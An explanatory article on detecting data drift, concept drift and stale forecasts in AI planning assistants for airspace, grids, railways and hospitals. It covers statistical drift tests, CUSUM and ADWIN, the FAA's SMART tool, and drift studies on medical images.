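# Data-drift alerts in AI decision support: detecting outdated predictions and prompting a new plan in safety-critical systems

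## What a drift alert does and where it is used

A planning assistant is software that predicts conditions such as traffic, weather, demand or risk, and proposes or supports a plan for a human operator to approve. The operator, who may be an airspace supervisor, power-grid dispatcher, train dispatcher or clinician, is responsible for the plan. Plans tend to stay in use after the forecasts they were based on are out of date. The afternoon staffing that a supervisor sets at noon is still in place at four o'clock, when the weather may be very different from the noon forecast. A drift alert is a message warning the operator that a change like this may have made a prediction unreliable.

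A monitor sends the alert when a statistic it tracks, such as the gap between forecast and observed traffic, crosses a threshold. A threshold that is too low causes false alarms (alerts when no change that matters has occurred), while one that is too high increases the detection delay (the time between a change and its alert). The alert doesn't itself produce a new plan. The re-planning trigger is the rule that determines when the assistant computes a new plan or asks the operator for one.

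### From inputs to action

Sensors, schedules and weather feeds supply inputs to a model, which turns them into a prediction. The assistant or the operator builds a plan on the prediction, the operator approves the plan, and other people carry it out. Each step takes time, and a result can pass through all of them without any note of how old its inputs are.

In an invented example, an airspace supervisor is planning the afternoon's sectors at noon. Sectors are blocks of airspace, each run by a controller team. For one sector, the assistant forecasts 34 flight entries in the hour from 15:00, so the forecast horizon (how far ahead the prediction reaches) is three hours. The standard error, a measure of how far such forecasts typically miss, is 3 entries. The sector's capacity is 40 entries an hour. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision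 Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that the main limit on airspace is how much of it controllers can monitor on the day. The capacity is two standard errors above the forecast, so the supervisor leaves the sector with one team instead of splitting it between two. Then a storm approaches, and pilots who would have flown through the neighbouring sector start looking for a way around it.

The chain can break at several points even when nothing is wrong with the model. The weather feed may freeze, so the model keeps receiving data that place the storm far to the west. The feed may work, but the assistant may recompute only once an hour. The assistant may recompute at once and show a higher figure in one corner of the display, while the staffing plan beside it is still based on 34 because nobody asked for a new one. Or the supervisor may read and believe the new figure, but find that the spare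 controller team went home at one o'clock.

### An outdated model and an outdated forecast

Write x for the inputs and y for the outcome, here the number of entries. A model learns from past pairs of x and y, and the joint distribution of those pairs splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x)

Data drift is a change in p(x), the distribution of a model's inputs, from that in its training data. Concept drift is a change in p(y | x), the relation between inputs and outcome, so the same inputs now call for a different prediction. Changed conditions means that the inputs behind one particular prediction have changed since the model made it, which can happen without either kind of drift. At 13:30, for example, a screen might still show a prediction made at noon, although the model would predict a higher number from the current inputs. The noon number is then a stale prediction, one that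 people still see or use although newer information would change it.

The approaching storm is a clear example of changed conditions. At noon the weather feed placed it far away, but by 13:30 it is close enough to shut neighboring routes. If the training data included many afternoons like this one, the model should handle it, and retraining would not help. Somebody has to run the model again on current inputs and then reconsider the staffing.

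As an example of concept drift, suppose that airlines used to hold flights on the ground whenever a storm blocked the neighbouring sector, but this spring they began flying around the storm, through the supervisor's sector. The same storm and schedules now lead to more entries into her sector. Refreshing the forecast every five minutes updates its time stamp, but the forecast is still too low. To fix this, engineers need to retrain the model on data from after the switch, which is slow because they have to wait for a fair number of stormy afternoons. The supervisor needs a response this afternoon, so she can use cruder measures, such as a wider safety margin, a simpler forecasting rule, or a phone call to the facility next door.

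Data drift is harder to act on because it may be harmless. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite a projected growth in air traffic of 2% a year, which would raise an average hour from 34 entries to about 36 in three years. A model that depends mainly on the count of scheduled flights will follow this growth without retraining, while one that relies on the season and the hour of the day will fall behind. A monitor on the inputs would detect the same shift in traffic in both cases. An alert for data drift is therefore a reason to check the model's recent errors, but only sometimes a reason to retrain it.

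Even a sound model's prediction can be out of date, for example when someone leaves the noon run on the display. A time stamp reveals this, but it doesn't show whether the model is sound, and a recent time stamp may even make an unsound model's bad prediction seem more credible.

Who receives the alert also matters, because the supervisor and the engineers can do different things about it. The supervisor can order a new forecast and reopen the plan, but only the engineers can retrain the model, and they have no authority to split a sector. If the alert reads only "drift detected", they have to work out which of them should act.

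A real event can fit more than one definition. A storm more violent than any in the training data changes the conditions behind the noon forecast, and it also leaves the model with little evidence for its predictions. One such storm hardly amounts to a new distribution, though a summer full of them would. Refreshing the forecast is still the sensible first step because it is quick. But the new forecast deserves less trust than its standard error of 3 suggests, because that figure came from milder afternoons.

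The same distinction applies to plans as well as forecasts. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), in *AI for the operation of critical infrastructures*, model decisions in power grids, railways and air traffic as Markov decision processes. In such a process, a decision-maker takes an action a in state s, and a function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′. A policy assigns actions to states, and the best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards up to the planning horizon. Changed conditions are a move to a different state, which a good policy already covers, so the decision-maker only has to apply it. Concept drift is a change in P itself, after which the policy may be wrong everywhere, including in states that were common in training. Mussi and colleagues also describe a partially observable version, in which the decision-maker receives only an observation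 that depends on the state. The frozen weather feed is an example, because the state changes while the observation stays the same.

### Assistants for grids, railways and airspace

Mussi and colleagues wrote their paper for AI4REALNET, a research project with European Union and Swiss funding. Its contributors include staff of the grid companies TenneT and RTE and of the Swiss and German railways. The project has drawn up use cases for each of the three kinds of network, and in all of them a human is in charge and an AI system helps to re-plan.

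The typical problem in power grids is congestion, which occurs when a line has to carry more power than it safely can. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe operators who combine expertise, live and forecast data, and simulations, and mostly search for remedies by hand because they have few automated tools. A remedy that an operator prepares in the morning depends on that morning's forecast of demand and wind. If the wind shifts, a different line may be overloaded.

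Railway dispatchers re-schedule and re-route trains after a delay or an infrastructure fault. The Swiss railway's Rail Control System already gives them real-time monitoring and dynamic routing. Dispatchers can notice changed conditions comparatively easily by checking trains against the timetable, but a prediction of how far a delay will spread can go out of date unnoticed.

Air traffic has the longest lead times. Flow management, which spreads flights and controller assignments to balance workload, can begin up to seven days before the day of operations. Leyli-abadi and colleagues consider this an advantage because people have ample time to review the software's recommendations. However, an early review also leaves more time for the weather and schedules to change afterward. Researchers are working on redrawing airspace sectors to even out controllers' workload, which would make the plan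 depend even more directly on the traffic forecast.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues find that decisions in these domains are similar in character, especially in railways and air traffic, and they propose one framework for all of them. In it, detected events trigger decision-making, so the design includes a re-planning trigger, at least on paper. The assistant's eight functions include working out the current context from simulator and environment data, and continuously monitoring the AI's behaviour for anomalies. These two functions correspond fairly well to the problems of outdated forecasts and outdated models. However, the functional description specifies no statistic or threshold, and the properties to be monitored, such as robustness and generalisation, are not quantities that an operator can watch during operations. The closest thing to an alert in their review of earlier work is Marot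 and colleagues' proposal for grid software that warns the operator in advance when confidence in an action is low.

AI4REALNET offers simulated environments for training AI agents: Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. An agent trained in a simulator receives a different distribution of inputs as soon as it is deployed in a control room, and its actions may also have different effects there. A monitor that uses the simulator as its baseline could therefore report drift before anything in the real network has changed.

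According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, GridOptions is the first AI-based decision-support tool in use in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. It searches for remedies that do well on several objectives and differ from one another, and presents evidence for and against each. The human operator weighs these options instead of accepting or rejecting a single recommendation, which is meant to keep people from relying on the tool too much or too little.

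This design seems to have both an advantage and a drawback when data drifts. If conditions turn against the operator's preferred option, the operator has others to choose from. But if all the options rest on one forecast, an outdated forecast undermines them all, and the evidence for and against each will look as thorough as before.

### The FAA's SMART tool

A much more public case is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), a planning tool of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The agency launched it on 21 September 2026 at the three big airports around Washington, according to WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). The supplier is Air Space Intelligence, a fairly small company that previously built software for airline dispatchers.

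The FAA's contract announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), presents SMART as one part of a larger replacement system, Flow Management Data and Services. SMART analyses airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace constraints to predict traffic flows and find conflicts before aircraft depart. The larger system estimates present and future traffic across the country, and the FAA plans for it to arrange local reroutes around severe weather. The supervisor's storm would therefore concern both SMART and the larger system.

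According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, FAA specialists in Washington study SMART's output, which draws on about 200 data streams, and forward scheduling recommendations to the national command center in Virginia. The command center sends them to individual facilities, where local managers decide whether to adopt them. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, relays a slightly different account, in which controllers themselves can heed or ignore the advice. The difference matters because a drift alert has to reach whoever has the old recommendation.

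The FAA has published mainly one sentence about forecasts that change. Its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, states that as conditions change during the day, SMART "continuously updates forecasts and planning recommendations". Updating is the right response to changed conditions, but the fact sheet doesn't explain how large a change has to be before anyone is notified, or whether an update recalls a recommendation that the command center has already sent out. Continuous updating also doesn't protect against concept drift, because an unsound model can update continuously too.

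FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave a House subcommittee a real example on 1 December 2026, reported in MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*. A storm moved faster than the FAA's weather information showed, and 19 flights bound for Reagan National Airport had to divert. Bedford argued that SMART's predictive weather data could have helped planners find routes around the storm. That depends on whether SMART's own weather inputs would have kept up with the storm, which his account does not establish.

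SMART was still in validation at the time of that hearing, but the FAA had already extended it to all 22 en route centers on 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. Bedford said that stakeholders had asked to try the tool on routes outside the capital region, and that it runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centers. If controllers keep authority over the separation of aircraft, a stale SMART forecast would cause harm through a poor plan, such as one that overloads a sector or diverts a flight needlessly, and controllers could still prevent a collision. Representative Rick Larsen replied that aviation labor groups were telling Congress the opposite about the tool's effect on controllers' work. Bedford did not name any benchmarks when asked which ones had shown that SMART was ready to expand.

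The early results are largely inconclusive. According to FAA figures reported by AVweb, 180 flights were rerouted in the 50 days since the launch, or three or four a day, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. These figures measure benefit, not forecast error. The 90-day validation period began on 21 September and ends before Christmas, so it includes no summer thunderstorms, and the tool served only one region for the first 50 days. The models may well have learned from past summers and from the whole country, but good results from autumn in Washington would be weak evidence of how the tool would perform in Dallas in July.

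In a letter of 9 October published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), members of Congress requested much of the missing information, including the validation of SMART's models and its performance in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages. They also asked whether the FAA records which recommendations people accept or override. A cut fiber-optic line halted flights in the Northeast on the day of the launch, and CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* attributes a nationwide ground stop of nearly five hours on 13 November to another telecommunications fault. Neither report blames SMART. But a tool with 200 data streams will sometimes lose a few, and if it keeps using the last value it received, a failed weather feed will look the same as steady weather.

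House Democrats also asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to investigate. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, they want it to examine, among other things, whether the FAA has measurable performance standards for SMART and a process for continuously monitoring it. Without such a process, the FAA could update every forecast on time and still not find out that the model producing them had become inaccurate.

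## Detecting a change in the input data

The number of flights that entered a sector between 15:00 and 16:00 isn't known until 16:00, but the schedules, weather readings and recent traffic counts used to forecast it are available much earlier. In hospitals, outcomes can take weeks or months to arrive, and paying experts to label cases is expensive. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, therefore recommend that hospitals monitor a model's inputs as well as its performance.

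An input-drift monitor compares a recent sample of inputs with an older sample, the reference, and raises an alert if they differ by more than chance would explain. Statisticians call this comparison a two-sample test. The monitor's designers have to choose the reference, the window of recent data, a statistic that measures the difference, and a rule for when the difference is too large.

### The reference and the window

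The training data are the obvious reference, because the model's published error figures apply only to inputs like those. Engineers can freeze this reference until they retrain the model, as in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), or let it move forward in time. KSWIN, an older method, does the latter by comparing the newest points in a window with a sample of the window's older points.

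A moving reference can miss slow change. If traffic grows by 2% a year, each month looks almost the same as the month before, while a comparison with training data from three years ago shows a difference of about 6%. A moving reference also stops producing alerts once it contains only data from the new conditions, even if nobody has retrained the model. A frozen reference keeps producing accurate but tiresome alerts until somebody does.

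The reference also has to account for the hour, the season and the weather. Suppose that the supervisor's sector averages 5 entries per quarter-hour over the whole day, with a standard deviation of 3, but 8 entries on summer afternoons, with a standard deviation of 2. An ordinary summer afternoon is then one standard deviation above the daily average, and a long enough run of them looks like drift. Missing a real change is probably worse. An afternoon count of 4 is close to the daily average, so the monitor would not flag it, but it is two standard deviations below normal for the time of day and could mean that a data feed has lost half the flights.

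One remedy is to compare summer afternoons only with past summer afternoons. This uses up data quickly: three summers contain 276 afternoons, and if one in ten is stormy, only about 28 are left to compare a stormy afternoon with. The alternative is to standardise each value,

z = (x − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the input x for that hour, season and weather. The monitor can then pool z-values from different hours, but they are only as good as the estimates of μ and σ.

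Weather needs particular care because it is an input that also affects other inputs, such as traffic. A monitor that compares stormy afternoons only with other stormy afternoons can't detect that storms have become twice as common. It makes sense to compare the weather with what is normal for the season, and then the traffic with what is normal for that weather. None of the experiments described below matches its reference data by hour or season, so they don't measure how many false alarms such matching would prevent.

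Choosing the window length involves a similar compromise. A short window responds quickly but is noisy, while a long one is steadier but mixes new conditions with old. The period from 14:00 to 16:00 contains only eight quarter-hours a day, so a window of 50 quarter-hours takes more than six days to fill. That may be soon enough for engineers deciding whether to retrain a model, but it is far too late for a supervisor with a storm approaching.

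### Four ways to measure the difference

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test handles one numerical input at a time. For any value x, let F_ref(x) be the share of the reference at or below x, and F_w(x) the same share for the recent window. The statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max over x of |F_w(x) − F_ref(x)|

For example, 40% of past summer-afternoon quarter-hours might have had 7 or fewer entries, compared with 15% of recent ones. If that is the widest gap at any count, D is 0.25. With a very large reference and a window of m observations, D exceeds roughly 1.36/√m by chance about 5% of the time. This limit is 0.19 for a window of 50, so a D of 0.25 would raise an alert. For a window of 20, the limit is 0.30, so the same gap could be due to chance.

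Running a KS test at the 5% level on each of SMART's 200 or so data streams would produce an average of ten false alarms per round even if nothing had changed. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, giving 0.00025 for each stream. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a round below 5%, but each stream must change much more before the monitor responds.

The population stability index (PSI) is common in industry. Engineers divide the range of an input into r bins and compare the share of the reference in each bin, p_j, with the share of recent data, q_j:

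PSI = Σ_j (p_j − q_j) · ln(p_j / q_j)

No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose four bins of traffic counts, from quiet to busy, each hold 25% of the reference data, and the recent shares are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The four terms are 0.137, 0.011, 0.009 and 0.071, so the PSI is 0.228. The first term makes up 60% of the total, so the main change is a shortage of quiet periods.

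By a widespread rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, one between 0.10 and 0.25 moderate change, and anything higher a significant change that calls for action. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, argues that these cut-offs have no statistical justification, because the risk of a false alarm depends on the number of bins and the sizes of both samples. Ba builds on a result by Yurdakul and Naranjo. With n reference observations and m recent ones, the quantity

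nm/(n + m) · PSI

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom if nothing has changed. When the reference is very large, this is nearly m times the PSI. For four bins the 5% limit is 7.81. A PSI of 0.228 from a window of 30 gives 6.8, which could be chance, while the same PSI from a window of 100 gives 22.8, which almost certainly isn't. The rule of thumb would label both "moderate".

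In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring without drift by drawing a daily batch of records from a census dataset with 14 features. With ten bins and an alert threshold of 0.2, the PSI raised false alarms on all 30 days when batches contained 50 records, on 29 days with 100 records, and on fewer than two days with 200. The chi-squared result explains much of this. A chi-squared variable with 9 degrees of freedom has an average of 9, so a batch of 50 has an average PSI of about 0.18 when nothing has changed, and some of the 14 features will nearly always exceed 0.2. At 100 records the average falls to 0.09, so 29 days of alarms is surprising. Nearly empty bins may be the cause. The formula is undefined if a bin is empty, and Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which avoids the problem.

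Singh's results for other detectors are harder to trust. A single test at the 5% level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, but he reports averages of 0.4 or less for the KS test. He also says the Bonferroni correction improved results substantially, but his detailed counts are identical with and without it. The warning about the PSI in small batches holds up, but his preference for the KS test needs support from other datasets.

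Neither the KS test nor the PSI, applied to one input at a time, can detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can, because it treats all the inputs at one moment as a single point. It relies on a kernel, a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two points are. A common choice is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ)

which equals 1 for identical points and approaches 0 for distant ones, with σ here a scale that engineers often set from the median distance between points. The statistic is then

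MMD² = average k within the reference + average k within the window − 2 · average k across the two

If two points from the same sample have an average similarity of 0.6, and two points from different samples 0.5, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the distributions are identical, it should be close to zero. To see how large a value chance could produce, the monitor pools both samples, shuffles them into two new groups and recalculates MMD², perhaps 999 times. If few shuffles reach the original value, chance is a poor explanation for it. The number of pairs, and therefore the computing time, grows with the square of the sample size.

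In the classifier test, engineers label every reference point 0 and every recent point 1, train a model on half of the data to tell them apart, and test it on the other half. If the old and new data have the same distribution, the model can only guess, so its accuracy should be near 50% when the two samples are the same size. On 200 held-out points, guessing gives 100 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a score of 120 is strong evidence of a change. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) refines the test by using the model's estimated probabilities instead of counting its correct answers, which retains information about how confident the model was in each answer.

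A practical advantage of the classifier test is that engineers can inspect the recent points that the model most confidently identified as new. But if the inputs include the date, the model will separate old from new perfectly without learning anything useful. Including temperature will cause almost the same problem because it indicates the season.

All four methods, in their usual form, assume that observations are independent. Traffic counts are not, because a busy quarter-hour tends to be followed by another. A window of 50 consecutive counts therefore carries less information than 50 independent ones, and a test that ignores this will raise too many alarms.

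### Monitoring a stream

Two-sample tests compare batches, but a control room receives data continuously. The cumulative sum (CUSUM), a method from industrial quality control, updates one number with each new observation:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

Here z_t is the latest standardised value, and k is an allowance that stops small random excesses from accumulating. The monitor raises an alert when S_t exceeds the threshold h. According to *CUSUM Control Charts*, a guide to the statistics package JMP, the method suits small shifts and gradual drift. SigmaXL, another package, defaults to h = 5 and k = 0.5, with k intended to detect a shift of one standard deviation quickly. The threshold h determines the average run length, and so how often false alarms occur.

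Suppose the traffic model for the supervisor's sector takes the recent number of entries as one of its inputs. The normal count for the hour and season is 8 per quarter-hour, with a standard deviation of 2. From 12:45, a few pilots start flying through the sector to avoid the storm. The sum starts at zero.

| Quarter-hour ending | Entries | z | z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | 7 | −0.5 | −1.0 | 0 |
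| 12:30 | 9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 12:45 | 8 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 13:00 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 13:15 | 10 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 13:30 | 11 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 13:45 | 9 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 14:00 | 11 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 14:15 | 12 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 14:30 | 11 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 |

No single count is more than two standard deviations above normal, so a monitor that triggers only when one count passes three standard deviations would not have raised an alert all afternoon. CUSUM raises an alert at 14:30 because it adds up the small excesses, but the detection delay is still an hour and three quarters. The alert comes half an hour before the 15:00 period the supervisor was planning for, and 90 minutes after the spare controller team went home. It also doesn't show whether the model is unsound.

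The same calculation can mislead if it uses the wrong reference. Against the daily average of 5 and standard deviation of 3, an ordinary afternoon count of 8 has a z of 1, so S rises by 0.5 every quarter-hour and passes 5 on the eleventh reading. Every working day, the monitor would raise a false alarm after two and three quarter hours of normal traffic.

This version of CUSUM detects only increases. To detect decreases, engineers run a second sum with the sign of z reversed. They usually reset S after an alert. Setting it to a positive "head start" instead of zero makes the monitor respond sooner if the problem persists. JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* cites calculations by Lucas and Crosier in which the head start had little effect when the process was behaving normally.

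Neither sum would detect a feed that froze on an ordinary value. If the traffic feed got stuck at 8, z would be zero at every step as long as the reference value stayed at 8. A KS test would eventually respond, because the share of counts at 7 or below would fall from 40% to zero. A simple check of the feed's time stamps would detect the freeze much sooner.

CUSUM also requires engineers to know the normal level in advance. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, proposed a method called ADWIN that learns the level from the stream and adjusts the length of its own window. The window grows for as long as the data are stable. At each step, the algorithm considers ways to split the window into an older and a newer part, and if the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit ε, it discards the older part and reports a change. For data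 scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the basic version of the limit is

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

where n₀ and n₁ are the lengths of the two parts, n is their total, and δ is the false-alarm rate that the user will accept. With δ = 0.05 and 50 observations in each part, the averages have to differ by 0.42, which is an enormous change. With 500 in each part, a difference of 0.15 is enough. A variant that takes the variance of the data into account is more sensitive.

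With ADWIN, nobody has to guess whether change will come over hours or months, and Bifet and Gavaldà proved bounds on its rates of false alarms and missed changes. But 500 quarter-hours is more than five days, so ADWIN seems better suited to detecting a lasting change in traffic than a single storm. It could also flag the daily cycle as a change if given raw counts, so it too needs standardised values. After ADWIN cuts its window, the new conditions become its baseline, so engineers who miss the first alert may not get a second.

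### Comparing with the inputs that a forecast assumed

Comparing inputs with the training data can show that a model is receiving unfamiliar inputs, but not that the noon forecast is stale, because an input can change greatly and still be familiar. For example, the noon weather data might place the storm 150 km from the sector at 15:00, while the updated data at 13:30 place it 30 km away. If the training data contain hundreds of storms at both distances, a data-drift monitor won't raise an alert, even though the forecast on the supervisor's screen is wrong.

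What the supervisor needs is a comparison between the current inputs and those behind that particular forecast. For this, the assistant has to store the inputs with every forecast it makes. It can then divide the change in each input by the typical size of such revisions, or it can run the model again and compare the two predictions:

Δ = f(x_now) − f(x_noon)

The second method is usually better because it weights each input by its effect on the prediction. If the forecast rises from 34 entries to 41, in a sector with a capacity of 40, the change clearly matters. If it stays at 34, the storm's new position probably doesn't matter, if the model is sound. An unsound model could produce the same forecast even when the change does matter, so the comparison with the training data is still useful.

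Comparing the inputs one at a time would also produce many trivial alerts. Flight plans give the time each aircraft should enter a sector, but Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling*, note that aircraft may deviate from the latest planned entry time even within the next 15 minutes. Over three hours, many of the entry times assumed in the noon forecast will be wrong. Most of these errors cancel out, as one flight moves into the hour and another moves out of it, and only the net effect matters to the supervisor.

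Wang and colleagues' own model predicts traffic from the positions, velocities and other characteristics of all visible aircraft at a single moment, without using past counts. This design would make the comparison fairly simple, since one snapshot contains all the traffic data used for a forecast.

An alert about unfamiliar inputs should go to the engineers, and one about a large difference from the noon inputs to the supervisor.

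### Experiments on images

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) published the best-known comparison of two-sample tests, *Failing Loudly*. They altered two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects, in ways such as adding noise, rotating the pictures or removing most examples of one class. They varied the strength of each change and the share of images affected, and ran the tests on samples of 10 to 10,000 images.

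Images contain too many pixels for most tests to work well on them directly, so Rabanser and colleagues first reduced each image to a short list of numbers. Running the images through the classifier being monitored and using the probabilities it produced was both the most successful reduction and the most convenient. KS tests on these probabilities, with a Bonferroni correction, detected 47% of changes from 100 images, 65% from 500 and 79% from 10,000, averaged over all the alterations. The classifier test detected only 21% from 100 images but 67% from 10,000. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large changes and 14% of small ones.

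A hundred hourly traffic counts take about four days to collect, so detecting even a large change would take days. Traffic forecasts have far fewer inputs than images, which should help. But successive counts depend on one another, and Rabanser and colleagues left open how to detect changes in such data.

They also found changes that did no harm. In a collection of photographs of objects on a turntable, they used one half of the rotation as the reference and the other half as the new data. The tests correctly detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. The tests even flagged the official division of the digit collection into training and test images, which is supposed to be random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. To separate harmful changes from harmless ones, they suggest asking people to label the images that the classifier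 test rates most likely to be new data, then checking the model's accuracy on them. This takes far fewer labels than a full evaluation.

Kore and colleagues used the same approach with 239,235 chest X-rays, taken between 2016 and 2020 in a hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, and a classifier for 14 kinds of abnormality. COVID-19 provided a natural experiment because it brought a previously rare pattern into the images while patients with other illnesses stayed away. The team sampled 500 images from each of two periods of about 30 days, set 30 days apart to reduce the chance that the same patient appeared in both. They lengthened the periods when the pandemic left too few patients. They then applied MMD to a combination of compressed images and classifier outputs.

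The monitor detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, with some delay. The classifier's performance, measured mainly by AUROC, barely changed. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen abnormal image higher than a normal one, here averaged over the abnormalities. The team concludes that performance is a poor indicator of data drift. That is true, but an administrator could also conclude that, by this measure, a drastic change in the patients did the classifier little harm. However, the average hides some damage. When the team artificially changed the mix of patients between hospital sites, the overall scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual abnormalities changed more.

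Detection again depended on sample size. In artificial tests with 4,000 images in each sample, the monitor detected an increase in the share of male patients only when it reached 40%. With 500 images it never did, so a small hospital might wait months for a reliable answer. Sensitivity also varied between age groups for no obvious reason. The monitor detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only at 30%. A hospital relying on this monitor could learn quickly about a change among its younger patients and miss a larger one among older patients.

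### Harmless changes and invisible failures

The turntable photographs point to the main weakness of input monitoring, and Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, have isolated it in a neat experiment. A typical image classifier first converts an image into a list of numbers h, here 1,024 of them, and its last layer then computes the output scores:

z = Wh + b

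The classifiers compute their scores as z = Wh + b, where h is the list of internal numbers, W is a matrix of weights and b is a list of constants. Adding a change δ to h leaves the scores the same if Wδ = 0, because then W(h + δ) = Wh. The classifiers had 11 effective output scores, so h could change in 1,013 independent directions without affecting the predictions. Badea and colleagues made six changes of this kind to chest X-ray data. A monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm for all six, and a monitor on the outputs raised none.

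The gap was similar but smaller when the team altered the X-rays in 30 more realistic ways, including blur, noise, rotation and lower resolution. The monitor on the internal numbers raised alarms in 97% of cases, and the output monitor did so in 52%. Typically, about 87% of the change in the internal numbers lay in directions that had no effect on the five scores the team was studying.

Monitoring only the outputs works better for some purposes, but not all. The average change in predicted probability was the best guide to how much the Brier score (the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes) would worsen. But it predicted the loss of AUROC poorly, and a measure based on the internal numbers did best there. In a follow-up with two other classifiers, the team deliberately shifted the output scores. The larger shifts worsened the Brier score and set off the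 output monitor every time, but they never set off the monitor on the internal numbers, which shows that a monitor sensitive to harmless changes can still miss harmful ones.

These alterations were artificial, and the two main classifiers fell short of the quality standard the team had set in advance, so the percentages are a limited guide to what would happen in a working hospital. But the result about harmless directions follows from algebra, and it also held for both follow-up classifiers, which were somewhat more accurate.

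Drift in a traffic model's inputs can also be harmless. If a model has access to 200 data streams but relies mainly on 20, drift in the other 180 can set off alarms while having little effect on the forecasts. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by giving more weight to the inputs that influence the predictions most. However, this weighting depends on the importance the model assigns to each input, which may be out of date.

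Failures are more dangerous when the inputs look normal. Some of these failures involve new combinations of normal values, as when the airlines switched to flying around storms. Storms are no more frequent than before, and traffic during them is no heavier than on a busy clear day, so a separate KS test on each input detects no change. If the inputs include recent traffic counts, MMD or a classifier test could in principle detect that storms and heavy traffic now occur together, after enough stormy afternoons.

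If the model's inputs are only the schedule and the weather, no input monitor can detect the effect of the airlines' decision. That decision changed p(y | x) but not p(x), so a test that receives only x gets the same data whether or not the change has happened. It will raise alarms at its usual false-alarm rate, even though the forecast is too low on every stormy afternoon.

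## Detecting that predictions have begun to fail

Forecast errors can reveal changes that don't show up in the inputs, such as the airlines' new habit of flying around storms. But an error can be measured only once the outcome is known, and by then the supervisor has already worked through the afternoon with one controller team.

### Evidence that arrives before the outcome

Engineers can score a 15-minute traffic forecast as soon as the 15 minutes are over. In Wang and colleagues' data, surveillance records arrive every four seconds, and an aircraft counts once if it appears in the airspace at any time during the interval. A monitor has to count aircraft the same way the forecast does. If a model predicts how many aircraft will enter a sector, but the monitor also counts those already inside, the monitor will report errors even when the predictions are perfect.

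A noon forecast of traffic between 15:00 and 16:00 cannot be checked until 16:00, but the same run probably includes forecasts for the earlier hours, which can be checked at 13:00, 14:00 and 15:00. If the model has begun to underestimate traffic in general, errors in these earlier forecasts should reveal it. They will miss a problem that starts later, such as a storm that arrives at 14:45. Errors at short horizons can also be misleadingly small. A 15-minute forecast based on aircraft already in the air counts those flying around the storm, so it can stay accurate while forecasts made three hours ahead get worse. Engineers therefore need a separate record of errors for each forecast horizon. They also need to know what the supervisor did, because if she turns flights away after seeing a high forecast, that forecast will look wrong.

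Successive forecasts for the same hour are another early signal. Suppose the forecast for 15:00 to 16:00 rises from 34 entries at noon to 41 at 13:30, and that the standard error is 3 at noon but only 2 at 13:30, when the hour is closer. If both forecasts make full use of their inputs, the revision is uncorrelated with the error that remains, so the variances add up:

3² = variance of the revision + 2²

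Revisions between noon and 13:30 should therefore have a variance of 5, or a standard deviation of about 2.2. A revision of 7 is more than three standard deviations, so something unusual has happened, and the supervisor can see this two and a half hours before the outcome is known.

The direction of the revisions also matters. If a forecast makes full use of its inputs, its next revision should be zero on average, because any predictable rise would already be in the forecast. Four rises in a row are weak evidence of a problem, since chance alone would produce four moves in the same direction about one time in eight. But if rises tend to follow rises over a whole season, the model is reacting too slowly to new data.

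Revisions can't expose a mistake that every version of the forecast shares, such as one caused by the airlines' change of habit. If the weather feed stops updating, the revisions will shrink, which looks reassuring. Unusually small revisions are therefore a reason to check the feeds, as large ones are.

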